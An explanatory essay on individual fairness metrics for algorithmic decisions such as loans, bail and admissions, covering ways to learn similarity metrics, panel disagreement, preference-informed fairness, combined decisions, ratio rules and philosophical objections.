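If a bank could learn a formula for the metric, it could compute distances without a panel. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) fits a Mahalanobis-type formula to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network produces to represent a word, a text or a person's file.

Their first method, FACE, starts from groups of items that should count as alike, such as "he" and "she" in a language task. It finds the directions in which the embeddings within a group differ most, and builds a metric that ignores those directions. The other method, EXPLORE, fits a metric to people's yes-or-no answers about whether two items are comparable. The assumed chance of a yes at distance d is 2/(1 + e^d), which is 100% at distance 0, 54% at 1 and 24% at 2. Training with the learned metrics improved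 fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

The error bound for FACE has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples and another that remains however large the sample. The second part arises because people in a "comparable" group may also differ in ways that matter, and the metric then ignores some of those differences. It is 1/(11 − 1) = 0.1 if the irrelevant variation within groups is 11 times as large as all the other variation, and 0.5 if it is only 3 times as large. In metric multifairness, this error would act like the bias b. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply uniform groups and EXPLORE when they often disagree.

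Sometimes people cannsupply comparable pairs. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, used average ratings from a review website to decide which American neighbourhoods are similarly safe. For defendants in the COMPAS data, they considered it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare people of different races fairly. They instead ranked defendants within each racial group by their COMPAS scores and matched them across groups by rank. This method resembles the corrective metric that Kim and colleagues suggested for loans. It avoids direct comparison between races by assuming that people who rank equally within their own groups should be treated alike.

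An embedding can replace the human judges. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this with a language model and 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical exams. They computed an embedding of every question, paired each question with its nearest neighbour, and gave the model both at once. They told the model to pick out the decisive clinical features, score every answer option, and score similar options alike unless the two cases differed decisively. They also told it to ignore age, sex and race unless they mattered clinically. When a question appeared in several pairs and got conflicting answers, they prompted the model to reconsider and kept the answer with the higher stated confidence.

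Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, answered 68% of the questions correctly when asked them one at a time and 84% when asked them in pairs, a gain of about 200 questions. One pair described two women, aged 43 and 48, with liver damage after an operation under general anaesthetic. The model correctly gave the anaesthetic as the cause in both cases.

A gain this large is unlikely to be chance, but the fairness instruction may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues did not test pairs without that instruction, or single questions with the same advice about clinical features. They also did not measure whether similar questions got similar scores, and they describe their results as "not always stable".

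One of their own examples shows why the embedding is a doubtful metric. It pairs two questions about the same research abstract, one about the reason for a large standard error and the other about the right statistical test. The texts are very similar, but the questions need different answers. An embedding's error on a given pair is the same every time, so sampling more distances would not average it out.

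### Learning a metric from triplet questions

The method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* uses only questions of the form "Is person i more similar to j or to k?", known as triplet questions. Unlike Ilvento's main method, it lets the experts make mistakes. It assumes that they follow a Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons:

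Pr[an expert answers "j"] = 1/(1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.5, an expert picks the closer person 73% of the time. If they are equal, the answer is a coin toss. The metric must again be Mahalanobis, and only a few combinations of features may matter. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each person i, it sets up a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those whom the experts place further from i. The time that the walk spends at each person reveals that person's squared distance from i, up to an unknown constant.
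2. It subtracts averages to remove the constants and computes a first estimate of the metric's matrix.
3. It improves the estimate by gradient descent, which means changing the matrix in small steps that make the experts' answers more probable.

Gradient descent alone might not find the right matrix, because the function it minimises is not convex. But the function behaves almost like a convex one near the true matrix, and the paper proves that the first estimate is close enough. After T steps with n people, the error is at most of the order of e^(−T) + 1/n.

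The theorem assumes that the experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplet questions, and the number of questions grows with the cube of the number of people. The experiments with artificial data simulated answers to half of the roughly 1.7 million triplets formed by 120 people. Those people form only 7,140 pairs, so a panel that could give numerical distances would cover every pair with less than 1% as many answers. However, a learned formula also applies to new people.

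The paper also tested the method on American employment data, credit card defaults and diabetes records. Each test used a randomly generated metric and simulated expert answers. A neural network was then trained to be individually fair under the estimated metric. The measure of fairness was the ratio between the network's loss on a similar person for whom it did much worse and its loss on the original person. A ratio close to 1 means that similar people get similar results.

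| Data | Ratio under the estimated metric | Ratio under the true metric |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent features | 1.0066 | 1.0032 |
| Artificial, correlated features | 1.0022 | 0.9962 |
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.9982 | 1.0028 |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 |

The two ratios never differ by more than 0.6%, so errors in the estimated metric hardly mattered. However, the main results include no network trained without the fairness condition, so they don't show how much unfairness there was to remove. Simulated answers also cannot test whether real experts follow the model.

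Earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt the Mahalanobis formula. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, a metric of this type, fitted to the COMPAS program's risk scores, misordered about 38% of test triplets, compared with 40% for straight-line distance and the 50% expected from guessing.

### Can comparisons supply an average?

If Ana is closer to Ben than to Carla, she is still closer to Ben when every distance doubles. Even error-free answers to triplet questions therefore cannot show whether the average distance on a set is 0.2 or 0.4. In the bank's lottery, an average distance of 0.2 would allow an average gap of 10 percentage points, and 0.4 would allow 20.

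In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale comes from the experts' mistakes, since people err more often when two distances are close. The scale therefore depends on how careful the experts are. If a more careful panel's log-odds of a correct answer are twice what the model assumes, the algorithm will estimate squared distances at twice their true value, which makes the distances 41% too large. A bank that used these distances could treat people more unequally because the panel had been more careful.

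Another obstacle is the unknown constant in the algorithm's first step, which the algorithm can remove only because it assumes a Mahalanobis metric. Under the arbitrary metrics that Kim and colleagues allow, adding 0.5 to the squared distance of every pair would not change the probability of any answer, so no number of triplet questions could determine the averages.

Comparing applicants with example pairs of agreed distance would work instead. Suppose a regulator first agrees on a set of example pairs whose distances are spread evenly from 0 to 2. For each random pair of applicants, a panellist sees one random example from the set and decides which pair is further apart. Two applicants at distance 0.6 are further apart than 30% of the examples. If the bank records 2 whenever the applicants are further apart and 0 otherwise, the average record for this pair is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, the true distance.

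The records are therefore correct on average, as metric multifairness requires, and the panellists never have to give a number. The worst-case bound on the number of judgements doesn't rise, because it already allows for answers of only 0 and 2. Mistakes in close comparisons mostly cancel out, except near the ends of the scale. The difficulty now is getting the ladder's distances right, because any error in them biases every average.

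The bank could also use score gaps as the scale, by asking whether a randomly chosen gap between two applicants' chances would be acceptable. Shah (2026) asked 60 people questions in nearly this form in *Elicited Adaptation*.

### How far people agree

Shah first had ten annotators judge 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. For each pair, they decided whether a risk assessment system should treat the two similarly. The profiles left out race, but each task's heading named the group. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for one group and 0.51 for the other. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If half of all answers were "similar", these values would mean that two annotators agreed on about 77% and 76% of pairs.

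Shah then showed respondents pairs of defendants that the fitted metric classed as similar, together with two risk scores, and asked whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. Thirty black respondents each judged 200 pairs of black defendants, and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs of white defendants. Kappa fell to 0.40 and 0.43. Shah also estimated the largest gap that each respondent would accept in at least 90% of cases. The middle half of these estimates ran from 2 to 10 percentage points among the black respondents and from 3.5 to 17.8 among the white respondents. People therefore agreed moderately on who is similar, but the gap they would accept between similar people's scores varied about fivefold.

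The other studies measured agreement less directly. Researchers for the 2019 study of COMPAS data recruited 29 Americans who reported having served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant rated the same 200 defendants' risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant them bail. One participant granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while another granted it to none of the defendants they rated that way. So even people who give defendants the same risk rating can disagree widely about what should happen to them. The participants also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant went on to reoffend, which gave them a reason to predict accurately but no particular reason to be fair.

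Jung and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates and gave each of them 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants. The students asked for a pair to be treated equally 1,432 times, about 33 per student. Jung and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to satisfy each student's constraints. For some students, a large reduction in unfairness barely raised the error rate, but for others, the best available method was little better than mixing the most accurate classifier with random guesses.

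The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. Among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the students judged different pairs. When the algorithm could choose which of the panel's constraints to break, it reached the lowest error rate possible without constraints by violating only about a quarter of them.

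When panellists disagree, metric multifairness averages their judgements, which can produce distances that no panellist believes. Averaging requires the bank to assign panellists to pairs at random, because if the more lenient ones judged most of the newcomers, their leniency would bias the newcomers' averages.

Satisfying every community can require much larger changes to the scores than satisfying any one of them. Shah gives an example in which four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One community wants a gap of at most 1/6 between the first two people and between the last two, while another wants the same limit for the middle two. The bank can satisfy either community by moving scores by 1/12. To satisfy both, it has to move some scores by 1/4, because the three limits together allow a gap of at most 1/2 between the first and last people. With n people, the change can be up to n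 − 1 times as large as the change needed for the most demanding community alone.

The choice of panel may matter as much as the number of judgements. The typical gap that respondents found acceptable half the time was 3.9 percentage points among the black respondents and 6.3 among the white respondents. The difference is about 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1, or half of a tolerance of 0.1. Shah's tests did not establish a real difference between the panels, and even a clear difference might have come from the cases, because the panels judged different defendants. Neither panel compared a black defendant with a white one, although a regulator would most need the panel's answers for comparisons between groups.

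## Objections since 2019: people's preferences and combined decisions

A panel can judge two people equally qualified even though they want different things. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that treating such people the same can hurt those whom a fairness rule should protect. Michael Kim and Guy Rothblum, two of the paper's four authors, had also co-written the 2018 proposal.

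Their example is a career fair for software jobs, where a university gives each student at most one interview and judges qualifications by grades. Three equally qualified students want to meet three different employers, X, Y and Z. Individual fairness requires all three students to have the same chance of an interview with each employer, so the university can't give each of them their first choice. It could send everybody to the most popular employer, but that would ignore any minority with different tastes.

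Economists have an older rule, envy-freeness, under which nobody may prefer another person's outcome to their own. It allows the three students to get their first choices, but it is too strict in a different way. If a fourth student with much lower grades also wants X and gets no interview, she envies the student who got X, and the university has broken the rule.

Preference-informed individual fairness relaxes both rules. Let π(i) be person i's allocation, meaning their chance of each outcome, and let D measure the difference between two allocations. For every pair of people i and j, there must be some alternative allocation p such that

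D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

Person i must get either an allocation close enough to person j's or one that i likes at least as much. The student who meets X could have had Y, like her equally qualified classmate, but she prefers X, so giving the students their first choices satisfies this requirement. The fourth student is far from the others on the metric, so the university is allowed to leave her without an interview.

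Kim, Korolova and colleagues also worked out how much individual fairness can reduce total welfare. Suppose everyone is equally qualified, each person values only one of k outcomes, and equal numbers want each outcome. Giving people their first choices would satisfy everybody. Individual fairness requires giving everyone the same lottery, so on average only one person in k gets what they want, and total welfare falls by a factor of k. If people may have arbitrary preferences over lotteries, the factor can be as large as the number of people, though this requires each person to value one particular lottery and nothing else.

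The preference-informed rule permits better outcomes but does not guarantee them. Suppose everyone is equally qualified and wants outcome p, while nobody values q or r. The decision-maker gains slightly more than 1/2 from giving a person p. It gains 1 from giving q to someone in the first half of the population or r to someone in the second half, and nothing from the reverse. Individual fairness requires it to treat everyone alike, so its best choice is to give everyone p. The preference-informed rule lets it give the first half q and the second half r, because nobody envies anyone else, even though nobody gets anything they value. Kim, Korolova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a minimum level of welfare as a separate constraint.

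### Preferences within a comparison set

Averaging over sets of pairs does not remove the objection, because differences in taste still widen the gaps between individuals, just as discrimination does. Suppose the university applies metric multifairness to interviews with X, where a score of 1 means a certain interview and −1 means none, and C contains the set of all equally qualified pairs. If a third of the students want each employer and everyone gets their first choice, 4/9 of these pairs get different results for X. The average gap is 0.89 and the average distance is 0, so the university fails badly. It fails even if men and women have the same mix of tastes, when statistical parity would hold.

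For a single yes-or-no decision, a regulator could count a pair's gap as zero whenever neither person would rather have the other's score. Suppose all the qualified members of group P want to see a job advertisement, but 30% of the qualified members of Q do not. Giving everyone what they want produces an average gap of 0.6 between the two groups, but the corrected gap is 0. The panel would not have to judge more pairs, and the corrected gap is still convex in the scores, so the 2018 learning algorithm could use it.

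Finding out what people want is difficult. Kim, Korolova and colleagues assume that preferences are known, but warn that a system might estimate a minority's preferences less accurately. The steakhouse's owners would also have a motive to claim that nobody in R wanted to see their advertisement. The objection has little force for loans, since nearly everyone who applies wants approval, but it matters more for jobs and advertisements.

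Building preferences into the metric solves only part of the problem. The metric could place students with different preferences far apart, but a large distance allows their chances to differ in either direction, so the university could still give every student the interview they want least. A single distance for each pair of students is also too crude when there are several outcomes, because two students who both want X most but disagree about Y and Z should have similar chances of meeting X but may have different chances of meeting Y and Z.

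### From scores to decisions

A bank with two multifair classifiers, f₁ and f₂, can choose between them at random. If it uses f₁ with probability q, an applicant's expected score is f(x) = q·f₁(x) + (1 − q)·f₂(x). By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ q·|f₁(x) − f₁(x′)| + (1 − q)·|f₂(x) − f₂(x′)|.

This also holds on average over every set in C, so the mixture, like the averaged rules of the 2018 algorithm, is multifair with the same tolerance.

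The probability q must be the same for everyone. Suppose f₁ approves all applicants and f₂ refuses them all. Each treats everybody alike, and a coin toss between them gives everybody a 50% chance. But if a bank uses f₁ in its city branch and f₂ in its rural branch, the bank approves every city applicant and refuses every rural one.

Fixed cutoffs are more dangerous. A cutoff at 0 turns a score of 0.01 into an approval (1) and a score of −0.01 into a refusal (−1), so a gap of 0.02 becomes a gap of 2. If everyone in P scores 0.01 and everyone in Q scores −0.01, the scores are multifair on every possible set with a tolerance of 0.1, whatever the metric. An auditor who checks only the scores would miss that everyone in P is approved and everyone in Q is refused.

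The lottery used throughout these examples, which approves x with probability (f(x) + 1)/2, avoids the problem. It gives members of P a 50.5% chance of approval and members of Q a 49.5% chance. The expected decision equals the score, so the guarantee also applies to people's chances of approval. The decisions themselves can still differ, since two people who both score 0 get opposite decisions half the time.

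The bank can do better by drawing one random cutoff between −1 and 1 and applying it to everybody. Each applicant's chance of a loan is the same as before, but two applicants get opposite decisions only when the cutoff falls between their scores. For scores of 0.01 and −0.01, that happens 1% of the time. The expected gap between two people's decisions then equals the gap between their scores, so the decisions also satisfy the inequality on average over the draws. However, the number of loans becomes unpredictable. With a cutoff of 0.9, for example, the bank would refuse almost everyone.

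### Several decisions about the same person

Systems that are each fair can also produce unfair results when combined. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) consider two advertisers, one offering jobs and the other household goods, who compete for the only advertising slot on a website. Each advertiser bids for a visitor with some probability. If both bid, the household goods advertiser wins because it pays more.

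Suppose two women are equally qualified for the job, and one has just had a child. The job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The household advertiser bids for the new mother with probability 0.8 and for the other woman with probability 0.2, which is fair if its metric places new parents far from everyone else. Each woman sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the household advertiser doesn't, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for the new mother and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for the other woman. On the scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the two women is 0 in the job advertiser's own scores and 0.6 in the combined outcome.

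Dwork and Ilvento proved that such failures are possible for any two tasks whose metrics put some people at intermediate distances, however the website settles ties. In their simple remedy, the website first picks an advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every visitor, and then lets only that advertiser decide. With even odds, both women see the job advertisement 25% of the time. This also preserves metric multifairness, because it multiplies every gap between people's chances by the same factor. But the website shows fewer advertisements, leaving the new mother's space empty 35% of the time instead of 10%, and the other woman's 65% instead of 40%.

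Checks on broad groups can make matters worse. A job advertiser who notices that too few women see its advertisement may bid more for women in general. It then outbids weaker competitors for women without young children but still loses new mothers to the household advertiser. Men and women may then see the advertisement equally often, even though new mothers almost never see it. A comparison set for mothers would reveal this, but the advertiser may have no record of who has children, and the law may forbid it to ask.

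Kim, Korolova and colleagues take a different view of nearly the same example. They consider it overly restrictive to require equal chances of seeing an advertisement for a technology job when a qualified parent would rather see one for toys. They proved that individual fairness can cut welfare by a factor close to the number of advertisers, even when the distance between two people for each advertisement equals the difference in how much they benefit from it. They disagree with Dwork and Ilvento about whether a person's current preference is a good enough measure of their interests. Dwork and Ilvento fear that a parent who prefers the toys every time may find, after some years without job advertisements, that her career has stalled.

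Loan applicants often approach several banks and need only one approval. Suppose five banks each give members of P a 20% chance and equally qualified members of Q a 15% chance. The score gap, which is twice the difference in probability, is 0.1 at each bank, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows it. If the banks decide independently, members of P get at least one loan with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and members of Q with probability 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%. The combined gap is 0.23, although every bank stays within the tolerance.

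Dwork and Ilvento found that this growth stops once applicants' chances of getting a loan are high. If a group of lenders is fair as a whole and gives every applicant at least an even chance of a loan, adding another fair lender that does the same keeps the group fair.

Sometimes a person needs two approvals. In another of their examples, a university admits ten equally able students, two of whom can pay their own way. The aid office seems fair because it offers every student a full package with the same probability, but the two who can pay can attend regardless, while the other eight can attend only if they receive aid.

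### Ratios instead of differences

Any rule that limits differences in probability is weak when the probabilities are small. For example, if a selective university gives no applicant more than a 5% chance of admission, a tolerance of 0.1 would let it exclude one group completely.

Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, studied a rule based on ratios, which Dwork and colleagues had introduced alongside the more familiar one:

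Pr[u is accepted] ≤ Pr[v is accepted]·e^{d(u,v)}.

At distance 0.7, one person's chance may be up to about twice another's, whether the chances are 40% and 20% or 0.4% and 0.2%. If one person has a positive chance, everyone at a finite distance from them must have one too.

Combined decisions are more predictable under this rule. Mossé proved that if several classifiers each satisfy it, the chance of at least one acceptance also satisfies it, with the largest of their distances. For example, if five banks each give one applicant a 20% chance of a loan and another a 10% chance, the ratio between the applicants' chances is 2 at each bank but about 1.6 for getting at least one loan. When a person needs every approval, the distances add. An admissions office and an aid office that each allow a ratio of 2 can together produce a ratio of 4.

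Mossé also showed that the rule limits the ratio between two groups' geometric mean chances, using the same Earthmover distance that Dwork and colleagues used for ordinary averages. If half of a group's members have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%, so generous treatment of some members cannot easily make up for poor treatment of others.

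The ratio rule can miss important differences when chances are high. Chances of 99% and 99.9% have a ratio close to 1, but the first person is ten times as likely to be refused. Ratios would also be hard to adopt for metric multifairness. A natural version would average the gaps between the logarithms of people's chances, but those gaps are not convex in the chances, so the proof behind the 2018 algorithm would no longer apply.

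### Whether similar treatment is enough

All of these objections accept that similar people should get similar treatment. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, denies that this principle defines fairness. Metric multifairness permits a college to reject every applicant, because the college treats them all alike, yet those who could have succeeded there can reasonably call this unfair. It also permits a program to raise every defendant's risk score for no reason, which the defendants can reasonably call unfair too.

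One reply is that these decisions are wrong without being unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that fairness notions should be based on comparisons, and if everyone is rejected, nobody is treated worse than anyone else. Fleisher answers that fairness also concerns whether people could reasonably reject their treatment, and that a definition that permits plainly wrong decisions does little to make software more ethical.

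In practice, whether a decision-maker would treat everyone equally badly depends largely on the loss function. A bank would earn nothing from lending if it refused every applicant, so it has its own reason not to. A court that counts only missed reoffenders as mistakes could rate every defendant as high risk at zero loss, and this would be allowed under any similarity metric because all defendants are treated the same.

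A deeper objection is that the principle has almost no content until somebody decides what makes people similar. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces this criticism to a long debate about Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Fleisher illustrates it with two universities. One trains its software on the past decisions of an admissions committee that favoured white applicants, and the software learns the same preference. This preference predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to account for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a black applicant with 1250 points much like a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write down a metric under which its decisions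 are individually fair. Only a moral judgement can distinguish the two approaches, and a university has to make that judgement before it can choose a metric.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that an algorithm which learns the similarity metric from data is itself a predictive algorithm, so somebody has to check whether it is fair. Using individual fairness for that check would require another metric, which would need its own check, and so on. Several equally accurate models may also imply very different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them.

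Eva would rather compare groups, requiring that the gap between two groups' average risk scores be no larger than the gap between their base rates. If 80% of one group and 50% of another repay, their average scores may differ by at most 30 percentage points. Like metric multifairness, this rule limits a difference in treatment by a difference between groups, but it needs no panel. However, it ignores why the base rates differ. In the earlier example, qualified borrowers in Q repaid less often because lenders had charged them more. Eva's rule would still allow the full gap of 20 points, which a panel could have ruled out.

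Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric always exists. Suppose an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has done years of charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Claire must be as far away after the retake as she was before, since Bridget's distance hasn't changed. But this contradicts the fact that Claire's application has improved, which must bring her closer to the ideal.

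The argument shows that no metric can represent every hesitation as an exact tie. This matters less for a rule with a tolerance, since a metric could put Claire 0.01 closer after the retake without much effect on anyone's treatment. Whether a single number can represent the trade-off between charity and science at all is a harder question. A panel's answers can always be averaged, but if its members are trading off values that have no common measure, the average may not deserve much authority.

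The best way to defend the metric is to concede that the moral judgement comes first. On this view, the metric records judgements that people have already made, and checking the inequality reveals decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher finds this view promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. Kim and colleagues similarly expected an outside body, such as a regulator, to settle the legal and ethical questions separately from training the classifier. Group conditions depend on moral judgements too, since someone has to choose the protected groups and decide which errors matter.

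Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. When they seem to, people usually disagree about what caused a disparity. A college that blames unequal test scores on discrimination can require equal admission rates or use a metric that treats 1500 points from a disadvantaged applicant like 1600 from anyone else. A college that attributes the difference to free choices has little reason to do either.

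He also argues that individual fairness doesn't fully treat people as individuals, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result. On that view, metric multifairness differs from the 2012 rule only in how coarsely it generalises.

How explicit the judgement is depends on what the regulator publishes. The public would learn very little from thousands of distances between anonymous pairs. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement under some metrics, and few readers could recognise such a metric from a list of numbers. The averages over comparison sets are easier to argue about. If a regulator announced that its panel had put qualified members of P and equally qualified members of Q at an average distance of 0.3, anyone could see that the bank is allowed to give them chances of approval that differ by 15 percentage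 points on average, and ask why.
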